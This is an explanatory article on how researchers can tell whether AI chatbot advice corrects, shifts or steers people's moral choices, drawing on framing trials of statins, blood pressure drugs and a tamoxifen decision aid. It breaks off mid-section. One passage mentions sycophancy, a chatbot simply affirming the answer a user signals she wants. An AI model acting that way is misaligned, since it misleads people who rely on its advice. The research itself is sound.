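# Measuring How AI Advisors Shift the Moral Choices of the People Who Consult Them

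## What it means for advice to shift a moral choice

AI moral advice is the guidance a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude gives people who ask what they ought to do. Since about 2023, psychologists have run experiments to test whether this advice changes people's moral views. Most of these experiments compare people's answers after advice with their earlier answers, or with those of people who got no advice. Recording a difference is simple, but working out what changed in the person is hard, because learning a fact and coming to care about different things can produce the same answer.

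In an invented but ordinary case, Ruth asks a chatbot whether to move her 84-year-old mother, who has dementia, into a care home. Her mother has fallen twice since Christmas and has said for years that she wants to die in her own house. Ruth leans towards yes at first, but twenty minutes later she has decided to keep her mother at home, with paid carers coming in twice a day.

### Three routes to a changed answer

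Perhaps Ruth had a fact wrong. She assumed that people with dementia seldom fall once they live in a care home, and learned from the chatbot's reply that residents fall often. This is a correction, since she still cares about the same things she did at supper.

Perhaps her beliefs about falls stayed the same, but the conversation led her to care more about her mother's wishes relative to her mother's safety. A value weight is how much a person cares about one consequence or principle relative to the others in a choice, and a value shift is a change in these weights.

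Or perhaps the wording changed her choice without changing her beliefs or her weights, which we call steering. The AI described the move as "taking your mother out of her home" when it could have described the same move as "getting her round-the-clock care".

A simple calculation shows how alike these shifts look from outside. Suppose Ruth scores her mother's move by multiplying the safety she expects it to add (out of 10) by the weight she gives to safety. She then subtracts how far it goes against her mother's wishes (also out of 10), multiplied by the weight she gives to those wishes. The wording of the advice can also shift the total. If the total is above zero, her mother moves.

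| | Safety: weight × gain | Wishes: weight × cost | Push from wording | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0 | +0.6 | Move |
| After a correction | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0 | −0.6 | Stay |
| After a value shift | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 | 0 | −0.5 | Stay |
| After steering | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | −1 | −0.4 | Stay |

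A researcher who records only Ruth's answer sees it change from "move" to "stay" but can't tell which row she is in. To find out, the researcher also has to ask what she now believes about falls and how she decides other cases.

Other cases matter because a change in how someone weighs values carries over to them, and only such a change should be called a value shift. Ruth will soon have to decide whether to lock the front door at night, which again sets her mother's safety against her mother's wishes. If she now weighs the two differently, her answer about the door should tend to change too, even though the door never came up in the chat. A correction about falls in care homes has no bearing on the door, and the effect of one phrase should fade once she reads the same facts in other words.

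Steering is the usual worry about framing effects, in which describing the same facts differently (in terms of survival instead of death, say) leads to a different choice. Ruth has particular reason to resent being steered, because neither her beliefs nor her values explain her choice. A correction helps her by standards she already held. A value shift is harder to assess, since people routinely change one another's values and are often glad of it afterwards. Measuring such a shift does not show whether it was good.

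People do not always fit this scheme neatly. Suppose the reply reminds Ruth that nursing her mother at home could wreck her own health, which she had left out of account. If she always cared about her health but had not seen that it was at stake, the reminder is a correction. If she had considered her health and dismissed the concern as selfish, and now does not, her weights have changed. A deeper objection is that, according to many psychologists who study choice, people often have no settled weights and form them only when asked. On that view, steering is harder to distinguish from a value shift, because the wording helps to form the weights. The distinction still holds as a matter of degree. A change that lasts and appears in cases nobody discussed is much more plausibly a value shift than one that disappears with the phrase that produced it.

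### Judgment, intention, act and value

Ruth's "no" could also mean two things. It may be a moral judgment that moving her mother would be wrong because her mother does not want to go, or it may be an intention to keep her mother at home. Turning down the place when the care home calls would be an act. Ruth's values are how much weight she gives to different considerations when she judges, plans and acts, and they show up only across many choices.

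People's actions often differ from their moral judgments. Ruth can think it wrong to move her mother and do it anyway because she is exhausted, or think the move right but keep her mother at home because she can't afford it. So an experiment in which people rate the rightness of an action on a screen gives evidence about their judgments, but doesn't show whether they would act on them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) separates intention from action. Participants rated their intention to follow a chatbot's advice straight after the conversation, and reported two to three weeks later whether they had followed it. The later measure still relies on self-report, since nobody observed what participants did.

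### How many people ask

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts such requests. The company, which makes Claude, randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and cut them to about 639,000 so that each user counted once. In roughly 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health and wellness made up 27% of the requests, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Ethics was a separate category and ranked below those four, so it accounted for under 1% of all conversations. That surely understates how often people raise moral questions, because the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic, and a question like Ruth's could easily be filed under health.

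Surveys give larger numbers because they count people instead of conversations. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from consumer surveys and usage data that up to 20% of users regularly ask chatbots for personal advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of American adults in May 2026, found that 27% of those who use the internet had used AI for some social, emotional or personal purpose in the past six months. This category is broad and includes amusement, but 53% of the people in it (about one in seven of all internet-using adults) said they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, and 31% of them had used it to explore major family issues.

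In the same survey, 71% of this group agreed that AI gives them good advice, and 59% found it very or moderately helpful for personal decisions. Fewer, 46%, had "complete" or "a lot of" trust in its information and advice, so some people who think the advice is good don't fully trust it.

People who seek moral advice from AI also differ from those who don't. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies in which 695 Americans in all said how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from never to once a day or more. People who prayed and attended services more often also consulted chatbots more often, even though some religious institutions have openly resisted AI in matters of faith. The correlation was 0.31 in one study and 0.33 in the other, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a moderate link, with religious practice statistically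 accounting for about a tenth of the variation in asking. A general habit of seeking moral advice, measured by how often people consulted 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, accounted for the largest part of the link. A greater readiness to regard chatbots as moral authorities accounted for a smaller part. The researchers surveyed each person only once, so they cannot say whether religious practice causes people to ask chatbots more often.

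### What a trial adds

Their result suggests that comparing users with non-users is an unreliable way to measure influence. If people who consult chatbots hold different moral views from people who never do, that difference could have existed before they used chatbots, along with the difference in churchgoing. Reading the conversations does not help much either. Anthropic concedes that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

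Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the advice, so the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. The people who do not get the advice form the control group, and their answers show what would have happened without it. A baseline is a measurement taken before any advice. Without a record of Ruth's first leaning, a researcher could not tell from her final "no" whether she had changed her mind. People often answer differently the second time for no reason, so a baseline works best when the control group has one too.

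The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, shows why a study of advice needs a control group. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to one of nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. In eight versions people discussed their health, career or relationships, and in the ninth, the control, they discussed their hobbies. Weeks later, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group. The difference is 16 percentage points, and even that compares advice about health and work with whatever suggestions come up in a chat about hobbies.

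Cohen's d is a standardised effect size, which lets readers compare studies that used different scales. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and 71% when it is 0.8, compared with 50% when there is no difference. A 95% confidence interval is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

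### The Wharton study of ethical advice

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), a study from the Wharton School in Pennsylvania, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, answered each dilemma after seeing one example of Appiah's style. Online participants, MBA students and a panel of 17 academics and clergy then judged the advice without knowing its source.

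GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale of usefulness (d = 0.08, confidence interval −0.16 to 0.30). The interval includes zero, so the study found no reliable difference. This doesn't show that the two were equally useful, since the interval is also consistent with a modest lead for GPT-4 or a slight one for Appiah. When other participants saw both answers side by side and had to choose the more useful one, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. Experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them for that figure to mean much.

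The second experiment, with 642 participants, concerned willingness to take such advice. People who saw only the dilemma preferred a human expert to ChatGPT in 72.6% of choices. Among people who read both answers, the human share was 53.2% with the sources labelled and 46.3% without labels. The drop from 72.6% is not clear evidence that reading good advice reduces resistance to AI, because the first group said whom they would rather hear from, while the others said which piece of advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference alone might account for some of the drop. The labelled and unlabelled groups can be compared directly because they answered the same question about the same texts, and labelling reduced GPT-4's share by about seven percentage points.

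Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average". If that is right, such advice might most strongly influence people who weigh values very differently from the average. The study can't test this because no participant gave their own view of a dilemma before and after reading the advice. It measured how highly people thought of the advice, which they could do without changing their own view.

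### Why medicine is a useful model

Medical researchers faced this measurement problem decades earlier. A woman with early breast cancer can often choose between having the breast removed and having only the lump removed, followed by radiotherapy. Survival is about the same either way, so the best choice depends on how she feels about losing the breast, weeks of radiation and the chance of the cancer returning in the same place. A decision is called preference-sensitive when the best option depends on what the person cares about. For such decisions, researchers make decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that aim to explain the options without steering the choice.

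Researchers have tested patient decision aids in well over a hundred randomised trials. The patients' decisions had no single correct answer, so the trials measured other things, such as whether patients understood the facts and whether their choices fitted the values they had stated. Other trials deliberately varied the presentation and recorded how far choices moved. Ruth's question has no single correct answer either, and anyone studying chatbots can use the same measures.

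The comparison is weak in places. A patient chooses mainly for herself, so it makes sense to test whether her choice fits her own values. Ruth is choosing for her mother, and a decision that fits Ruth's values could still wrong her mother. The bigger problem is that a conversation, unlike a decision aid, is not a fixed text. A researcher can change how one number in a leaflet is presented, leave every other word alone, and see whether patients choose differently. Two people assigned to the same chatbot, however, may read opposite advice, so an average effect near zero could conceal strong pushes in both directions. The advice also depends on what the user types. If Ruth reveals which answer she wants, the chatbot may simply affirm it (sycophancy), and a researcher who later finds that she agreed with the advice will have trouble telling whether the chatbot influenced her or she influenced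 the chatbot. Random assignment doesn't remove that difficulty, because it determines only who has the conversation, not how it goes.

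## Risk statistics and framing in trials of statins and blood pressure drugs

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) tested whether wording changes the choice between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. They asked 238 patients with other illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having the disease and choose a treatment. More patients were alive five years after surgery (34 in 100, against 22 after radiotherapy), but 10 in 100 died during or soon after the operation, while nobody died during radiotherapy. Some participants read how many patients survived, and others read how many died. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that 18% preferred radiotherapy in the survival version and 44% in the mortality version. The wording affected experienced physicians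 as much as patients. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the effect to people seeing a rise from no deaths to 10 as larger than a fall from 100 survivors to 90.

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suggest that some people misread the mortality version. It lists 10 deaths by the end of surgery, 32 by the end of the first year and 66 by the end of the fifth, and each figure includes the earlier ones. Some of the Italian students they tested added the three together and got 108 deaths among 100 patients. With the original wording, 22% chose surgery in the mortality version and 64% in the survival version. When Macchi and Zulato gave the later figures as new deaths (22 more, then 34 more), 71% chose surgery, close to the 73% in the matching survival version. Only 45 people read each version, so the experiment could have missed a remaining framing effect of up to about 20 percentage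 points. Still, part of the apparent steering in a classic experiment may come from readers miscounting the deaths.

### One benefit, six statistics

In 2002, researchers led from the Norwegian Knowledge Centre for the Health Services began a series of online trials that recorded people's values along with their choices. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2008) report the pilot in *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects*. They asked 770 people to imagine that they had high cholesterol and were deciding whether to start a statin, a daily pill that lowers cholesterol, at a cost of $50 a month. Participants first rated from 0 to 100 how much three consequences mattered to them: getting heart disease, paying for the statin and taking a pill every day. Each person then saw one of six statistics, assigned at random, and said whether they would take the statin.

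All six describe the same benefit. Without statins, the imaginary patient had a 6% risk of developing heart disease within ten years, and statins cut that risk by 30%. This is a drop of 1.8 percentage points, to 4.2%, so the drug prevents heart disease in 1.8 of every 100 people. Dividing 100 by 1.8 gives about 56 people treated for each case prevented. At one tablet a day for ten years, they take about 203,000 tablets. The table shows this arithmetic and the share of each group that chose statins.

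| Statistic | The same benefit | Chose statins |
|---|---|---|
| Relative risk reduction | Risk falls by 30% | 86% |
| Absolute risk reduction | Risk falls by 1.8 percentage points | 63% |
| Number needed to treat | About 56 people treated per case avoided | 63% |
| Event rates | 6% without statins, 4.2% with them | 60% |
| Tablets needed to take | About 203,000 tablets per case avoided | 69% |
| Natural frequencies | 60 in 1,000 without statins, 42 in 1,000 with them | 61% |

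The first row has a different result from the other five, and it is also the only relative statistic. A reader who knows only that the risk falls by 30% cannot work out how many people benefit, because 30% off a risk of 60% would spare ten times as many people as 30% off a risk of 6%. The other five are absolute statistics, which convey the size of the benefit, though some need a little arithmetic.

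### Separating a push from a loss of values

Carling and colleagues turned each person's ratings into a single number, the relative importance score, by subtracting the ratings for cost and daily pills from the rating for heart disease. Someone who rates heart disease at 90, cost at 30 and pills at 20 scores 40. Someone who rates them at 60, 70 and 50 scores −60. If people choose in line with their values, the first person should be more likely to take statins than the second. The researchers also tried three more elaborate ways of weighting the ratings, but these predicted choices no better than subtraction.

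They then related scores to choices using odds, which are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no. A 50% chance has odds of 1, and a 75% chance has odds of 3. Log odds are the natural logarithm of that number, so they are 0 at an even split, positive when most people say yes and negative when most say no. For each statistic, the researchers fitted a straight line:

log odds of choosing statins = intercept + slope × score

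The intercept is the log odds for a person who scores 0. The slope is how much the log odds rise with each extra point.

A statistic can change the intercept or the slope. If it raises only the intercept, everyone becomes more willing to take statins, whatever they care about, much as the wording lowered Ruth's total without changing her weights. If it flattens the slope, people who dread heart disease and people who dread daily pills make more similar choices, so their values affect those choices less. If the slope were zero, someone's ratings would not help predict their choice.

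In the pilot, the line for the relative risk reduction lay above the others at every score. Among people with a score of −48.5, those who saw an absolute statistic split evenly (odds of 1). The odds were 3.1 times as high for those who saw the relative reduction, which gives a probability of 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or about 76%.

Carling and colleagues report a range of 3.1 to 5.8 for this odds ratio. The 5.8 applies to people at the upper quartile, the score that only a quarter of participants exceeded, and most of them favoured statins anyway. The published figures imply that about 72% of them would choose statins after an absolute statistic and 94% after the relative one, a gap of 22 percentage points. The same odds ratio would turn an even split into 85% (5.8 ÷ 6.8), but the odds ratio at the even split is 3.1, which gives a gap of 26 points. The odds ratio almost doubles while the gap gets slightly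 smaller, so a reader can overestimate an effect from an odds ratio much as from a relative risk.

After deciding, participants saw all six statistics and said which they preferred. The relative reduction was chosen by 51%, twice as many as chose natural frequencies, the next most popular. People who had seen the relative reduction before deciding were about as confident in their decisions as the other participants. A researcher who measured only preference and confidence would therefore have missed that the relative reduction was the one statistic that sharply raised uptake.

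### The larger statin trial

The pilot also suggested that some statistics weaken the link between values and choices. The slope for event rates was so shallow that it could have been zero, as if people who saw "6% without, 4.2% with" had ignored their own ratings. The slope for the absolute risk reduction looked unusually steep. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) tested both ideas in a trial of 2,978 people, mostly from the United States and Norway, with the same scenario and six statistics.

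The results supported neither idea. The slope for event rates was clearly above zero (0.013, confidence interval 0.007 to 0.018), and the slope for the absolute risk reduction was no steeper than the rest. The pilot's flat line, which came from 135 people, was probably noise. The intercept for the relative reduction was again higher than the others, though by less than in the pilot. About 74% of people who saw the relative reduction chose statins, compared with 51% to 56% in the other groups. At the score where the other groups split evenly, the odds ratio was 2.4 (1.8 to 3.2), which means about 71% of this group would choose statins. The preference for the relative reduction also weakened, with 30% liking it best and 31% liking natural frequencies best.

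Predicted choices at three scores show the size of the push.

| Relative importance score | After an absolute statistic | After the relative reduction | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (lower quartile) | 46.4% | 66.3% | 20 |
| 31 (median) | 55.1% | 76.3% | 21 |
| 60 (upper quartile) | 62.7% | 83.5% | 21 |

Among people who saw an absolute statistic, uptake was 16 points higher at the upper quartile of the score than at the lower quartile. Showing the relative reduction instead raised uptake by 20 or 21 points. So across the middle half of participants, the statistic they were randomly assigned to see made more difference than their own ratings did. At the even split, seeing the relative reduction added 0.88 to the log odds of uptake. Each point of the score added about 0.011, so seeing the relative reduction had the same effect as scoring roughly 80 points higher.

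People shown the relative reduction still consulted their values. The slope for the relative reduction was at least as steep as the others (0.015, against 0.011 for the absolute statistics combined). In the pilot, too, scores separated those who chose statins from those who refused them better in this group than in any other. This matters for studies that use value concordance, which is how well a person's choice fits their stated values. If a researcher checks only whether people who care more about heart disease are more likely to choose statins, the most persuasive statistic will score best. The check can't detect influence that affects everyone equally, because that influence doesn't change which people are more likely to choose statins than others.

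The relative reduction may make people too keen on statins, or absolute figures may make them too reluctant, and the two lines don't show which is true. The first is more plausible, because five differently worded absolute statistics all convey the size of the benefit and led to nearly the same uptake. The intercept may be higher because people pictured a benefit larger than 1.8 in 100, which would be a false belief, or simply because the bigger number impressed them.

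*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 100 studies of how people respond when they compare probabilities, and concluded that relative differences influence people more than absolute differences do.

### Blood pressure and the search for a benchmark

One way to judge which presentation misleads people is to give everyone all the information afterwards and see what they then decide. *The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010) did this with 1,528 people recruited through a Norwegian television health programme. Participants imagined being a 40-year-old man with high blood pressure and no other risk factors. They rated how important it was to avoid heart attack and stroke, side effects, and the inconvenience of treatment. The man's ten-year risk of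 heart attack, stroke and related disease was 70 in 1,000 without drugs and 56 in 1,000 with them.

One group read those figures. Another read the same facts as the number of people who would avoid disease, 930 without drugs and 944 with them. A third saw the number of cases per year, about 7 without drugs and 5 or 6 with them, and a fourth got no figures. Everyone then decided whether to take the drugs. They decided again after seeing all three presentations together, along with fuller information about high blood pressure and its treatment.

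| What people saw first | Would take drugs, first decision | Would take drugs, second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers escaping disease | 55.9% | 39.7% |
| Numbers getting disease, over ten years | 66.4% | 45.8% |
| Numbers getting disease, per year | 62.8% | 48.9% |
| No figures | 80.3% | 52.6% |

On the first decision, uptake was about 10 percentage points higher when people read how many get ill than when they read how many stay well. Carling and colleagues suggest that 70 and 56 seem further apart than 930 and 944, although both pairs differ by 14. This resembles Tversky and Kahneman's account of the lung cancer result. Framing also affects doctors. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of general practitioners, imagining themselves as a 55-year-old woman, would take a drug that halved their risk of cardiovascular death. Only 18% would take one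 that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, which is the same benefit.

The wording in the blood pressure trial changed how many people said yes, but the slopes did not differ reliably between groups, so the wording did not clearly change how much people's values affected their answers.

More surprisingly, four in five people in the group that saw no figures would have taken the drugs, presumably because they imagined a much larger benefit than 14 in 1,000. Once everyone had the full information, uptake across the trial fell to 46.9%. Both framings had therefore brought people closer to the choice they made when better informed, and the framing in terms of staying well had brought them closest. A control group is still needed to measure whether advice had an effect, but it doesn't show what people would choose if they understood the matter. In this trial, treating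 every departure from the control group as a distortion would have meant treating what people learned from the figures as a distortion too.

The second decision is a reasonable but imperfect benchmark. It followed new facts about treatment as well as the combined framings, so the drop doesn't measure framing alone. Overall, 26% of people changed their minds, mostly from yes to no. The groups also didn't fully converge. The second column of the table still ranges from 39.7% to 52.6%, more than chance would explain, even though everyone had by then read the same material. Carling and colleagues think that people may be reluctant to go back on an answer they have just given. This result somewhat weakens persistence as one of the signs that would distinguish a value shift from steering, since an effect can outlast the phrase that caused it merely because people stick to their first answer.

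The reluctance may depend on the setting. Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, interviewed 1,169 people aged 40 to 59 in the Danish city of Odense about a drug to prevent heart attacks. Of those told the relative risk reduction, 73% consented, compared with 67% of those told the absolute reduction and 56% of those told how many extra months, on average, people would live without a heart attack. Most of these differences disappeared later in the same interview, when the interviewers presented all the formats together with a picture and consent in the three groups ended at 67%, 67% and 64%.

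### From imagined patients to real prescriptions

Participants in the trials above did not have to take any medicine, but the Danish IMPACT trial tested two of the formats on people deciding about their own treatment. *Impact of effectiveness information format on patient choice of therapy* (Harmsen, Jarbøl and colleagues, 2013) describes its design. The researchers randomly assigned each participating general practice in Southern Denmark to one format, so that no doctor had to switch between them. Patients were 40 to 69 years old, had raised cholesterol by Danish guidelines and had neither diabetes nor known heart disease.

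Doctors in one group told patients how many percentage points a statin would take off their risk of dying within ten years. Doctors in the other group told patients how many months it would add to their lives. For example, a 65-year-old non-smoking man with normal blood pressure but very high cholesterol would hear from the first group that about 7 in 100 people like him die within ten years without the drug and about 6 in 100 with it. The second group would tell him that he could expect to live another 16 years on average, and four months longer if he took statins for life. The researchers then checked a regional database to see which patients had collected a statin prescription within three months.

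Before the trial, Harmsen and colleagues expected 80% of patients to collect a statin prescription after hearing the risk figures and 60% after hearing the months of life gained. Only 25.0% of the risk group (32 of 128 patients) and 5.4% of the months group (6 of 112) did so. After adjusting for similarities among patients of the same doctor, the odds ratio was 8.3 (confidence interval 2.0 to 34.6). The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. The two groups were equally confident in their decisions and equally satisfied with the conversation.

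The hypothetical choices correctly predicted which format would lead more real patients to take a drug, but greatly overestimated how many would. In the Odense interviews, 67% of people agreed to an imaginary drug when its benefit was given as an absolute risk reduction and 56% when it was given as extra months, a gap of 11 points. Among real patients, 25% and 5% collected the drug, a gap of 20 points. Part of the drop in uptake may reflect differences in the patients' risks and in the benefits on offer, but the researchers' own forecast for real patients was also far too high.

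There are also reasons for caution about the ranking. Doctors chose which patients to invite after learning which format they were to use, and 22 of the 56 doctors who had signed up enrolled no patients. Nobody recorded the consultations, so we don't know how closely doctors kept to the script. The trial included neither the relative risk reduction nor a contrast between survival and death, so it is unclear whether the effects seen in the Norwegian trials would carry over to real prescriptions. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about related research in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. They judge the evidence that number formats and framing change perceptions to be far stronger than the evidence that they change people's intentions or health behaviour.

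### How far to trust the ratings

The Norwegian trials relied on volunteers, and few people volunteered. For the pilot, a marketing company sent about 700,000 emails, and the analysis included 770 people. Nearly half of them had at least 17 years of education, at a time when about 8% of Americans had a master's degree or more. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, so the differences between them are valid for these volunteers. The size of the effect is uncertain for everyone else, especially because the more educated participants were less inclined to take statins.

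The relative importance score is also crude. It gives a point of worry about cost the same weight as a point of worry about heart disease, and in the statin trials it left out side effects, which participants had read about but never rated. In the pilot, a randomly picked person who chose statins had a higher score than a randomly picked person who refused them about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random error in ratings makes their effect on choices look weaker than it is. The statistic may therefore have seemed to matter more than people's ratings partly because the ratings were poor, and a better measure of values might reverse that finding.

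The hardest assumption to defend is that participants' values didn't change between rating the three consequences and making a decision a minute later, after seeing a statistic. Rating heart disease first might make it more prominent in the decision, which would be an order effect. Reading that a pill cuts the risk of heart disease by 30% might also make people care more about heart disease, which is a harder problem. If everyone's concern rose by the same amount, the fitted line's intercept would rise and its slope would stay the same. The same would happen if the statistic steered people's choices without changing their values, so the intercept can't distinguish the two.

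The larger statin trial offers weak evidence on this point. Its website let people return to earlier screens and change their ratings after seeing the statistic, as long as they had not yet decided. The group that saw the relative reduction had the highest average score, 29.1, while the other groups averaged between 22.2 and 27.0. Chance could easily explain this difference, which is also far smaller than the 80 points needed to match the observed push. A second set of ratings after the decision would have tested the assumption directly, but Carling and colleagues did not collect one. That omission may be acceptable when only one number on a screen varies, but a chatbot that spends twenty minutes discussing what matters to someone gives that person much more opportunity to rethink the ratings.

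## The tamoxifen decision aid and the test of informed choice

In the statin and blood pressure trials, researchers changed a statistic or two on a short web page. Guide to Decide, an American website for women at raised risk of breast cancer, is closer in scale to a long conversation. Women spent an average of 49 minutes reading it and answering questions about it. In one randomised trial, researchers compared versions of the website to find out whether its design biased women. In another, they compared women who had read it with women who had not, and scored whether each woman's choice was informed.

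The website explains tamoxifen, a daily pill that can halve a healthy woman's risk of developing breast cancer. The researchers invited women whose five-year risk was at least 1.66%, and participants' average risk was about 2.5%. Halving that average would prevent breast cancer in about 12 or 13 of every 1,000 women over five years. Tamoxifen also makes broken bones less likely, but it raises the risk of cancer of the womb lining, blood clots, cataracts, hormonal symptoms and sexual problems. The decision to take it is therefore preference-sensitive. The website gave each woman estimates tailored to her risk, age and race, and its makers did not design it to persuade anyone to take the drug.

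### Sixteen versions of one website

*Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (Ubel, Smith and colleagues, 2010) recruited 663 women and varied five features of the website at once. Women read about the risks of tamoxifen either before or after its benefits. They saw the figures in a table or in pictographs, which are grids of symbols with the affected people highlighted. Some women also saw their chances of colon cancer, heart attack and death from any cause, for context. The website gave either the total risk with and without tamoxifen or the risk that tamoxifen adds, and it showed cases out of 100 or 1,000.

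Five features with two settings each can combine in 32 ways, but the team built only 16 of these versions. (*Using Fractional Factorial Designs to Untangle the Effects of Patient Decision Aids* (Fagerlin, Nair and colleagues, 2005) gives the number of combinations as 64, which seems to be a slip.) A full factorial design tests every combination, and a fractional factorial design tests a carefully chosen subset.

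A smaller, invented trial shows why testing only some of the possible combinations can be enough. Suppose a team wants to test only order, pictographs and context with 600 women. It builds four versions and randomly assigns 150 women to each.

| Version | What comes first | Format | Other diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Risks | Table | Left out |
| B | Risks | Pictographs | Included |
| C | Benefits | Table | Included |
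| D | Benefits | Pictographs | Left out |

To test order, the team compares the 300 women who saw A or B with the 300 who saw C or D. Half the women in each group saw pictographs and half got context, so those features cancel out. The team tests pictographs by comparing B and D with A and C, and context by comparing B and C with A and D. Every comparison uses all 600 women, whereas three separate trials with groups of 300 would need 1,800.

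This saving can lead the team to credit one feature with an effect that comes from a combination of the other two. Suppose context does nothing, but pictographs make tamoxifen more attractive when the risks come first and less attractive when the benefits do. Ratings are then high for B and low for D, so the two versions with context have higher ratings on average than the two without it, and the team would wrongly conclude that context made the difference.

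Sixteen versions were enough to avoid this mistake in the real trial. Sixteen group averages are just enough to estimate the overall average, the separate effects of the five features and the joint effects of the ten possible pairs. The team chose not to isolate effects that depend on three or more features together, assuming that few of these would matter. It needed the pairwise effects because its main finding was about how context changes the effect of order. Only about 40 women saw each version, too few to compare individual versions with each other.

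The design is just as useful to someone who does want to persuade. Green used a full factorial design to test five components of a leaflet on hormone therapy for women who have had breast cancer. Green wanted to find the content that best changed the women's beliefs about the treatment.

### Whatever comes last

Ubel and colleagues found that women who read about tamoxifen's risks before its benefits thought more favourably of the drug than women who read about the benefits first. This was probably a recency effect, in which the information a woman read last was freshest in her mind when she answered.

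*Decision Aid Design Decisions Had Significant Impact on Patients' Knowledge, Risk Perceptions* (Fagerlin, Smith and colleagues, 2006), an earlier report on the same trial, lists some of the answers that differed with the order of the information. Women who read the risks last worried more about side effects and thought them more common. The p-values were below 0.02, meaning that if order made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large less than 2% of the time. They do not show how large the effects were.

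An older experiment by Bergus, Levin and Elstein, described by Heard, Rakow and Foulsham (2018) in *Understanding the effect of information presentation order and orientation on information search*, gives a better idea of the size of the order effect. Patients in a doctor's waiting room rated aspirin treatment on a 100-point scale before and after learning about its benefits and risks. Ratings fell by 10.9 points when the risks came last and by 5.2 points when the benefits came last. The difference is under six points, yet the people who read the benefits last were more than twice as likely to consent to treatment. A small shift in ratings can change many decisions if many people are close to consenting. The effect appeared only for a low-risk treatment, so the figure can't be assumed to apply to tamoxifen.

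Only 5.8% of the women in the tamoxifen trial said they were likely to take the drug within a year, and three months later, three reported having started it. The order of the information changed how they thought about tamoxifen, but few were likely to take it whichever order they saw.

Researchers can check some of the order effect against the facts. If one group of women thinks blood clots are more common than the other group does, researchers can ask both groups to estimate the rate and see whose estimates are further from the figure on the screen. They can't check worry this way, because nobody knows how worried a woman should be about a rare stroke.

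More careful writing can't solve this problem, because a decision aid has to present the risks and benefits in some order. Randomizing the order balances the website on average, but each woman still reads only one version. Putting risks and benefits side by side doesn't help much either. Heard and colleagues tracked the eyes of 44 students reading tables about four common treatments, and the students mostly read one whole block before moving to the other, starting at the top or on the left. They spent about half their time on the benefits when these came first, but only about 40% when the risks did. Each extra percentage point of time on the benefits was associated with a rating 0.02 points higher on a seven-point scale, so a ten-point difference would correspond to about a fifth of a rating point. This works against the recency effect, since putting risks first leaves the benefits freshest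 in memory but also draws less attention to them. Designers can't be sure which effect will be stronger on a new page without testing it.

Ubel and colleagues report that the order effect in the tamoxifen trial disappeared among women who also read about competing health risks. This information may have given them a fixed scale for judging the side effects, so the last thing they read mattered less. The 2006 report states only that such context decreased order effects for several answers. About 330 women received it, so the trial could easily have missed a small order effect among them.

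The version with context wasn't neutral either. It made women less interested in seeking more information about tamoxifen (p = 0.01), possibly because breast cancer seems less threatening next to heart attacks. Someone also had to choose which diseases to list, and a list of rarer ones might have made breast cancer seem more threatening. If women reach the same view in both orders, a researcher can conclude that order isn't affecting their view, but something else on the page still could be.

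Chatbot replies have the same problem. A reply to Ruth has to mention either her mother's safety or her mother's wishes last. A researcher could have the chatbot give different people the same reasons in opposite orders, which would at least show how much of its influence comes from the order.

### When a picture puts people off

Pictographs made women less likely to say they would take tamoxifen in the next year (p < 0.02), so it matters more whether the pictographs misled them. Women who saw them rated their own risk of breast cancer higher, which ought to make a preventive drug more appealing, but they also thought side effects were more common.

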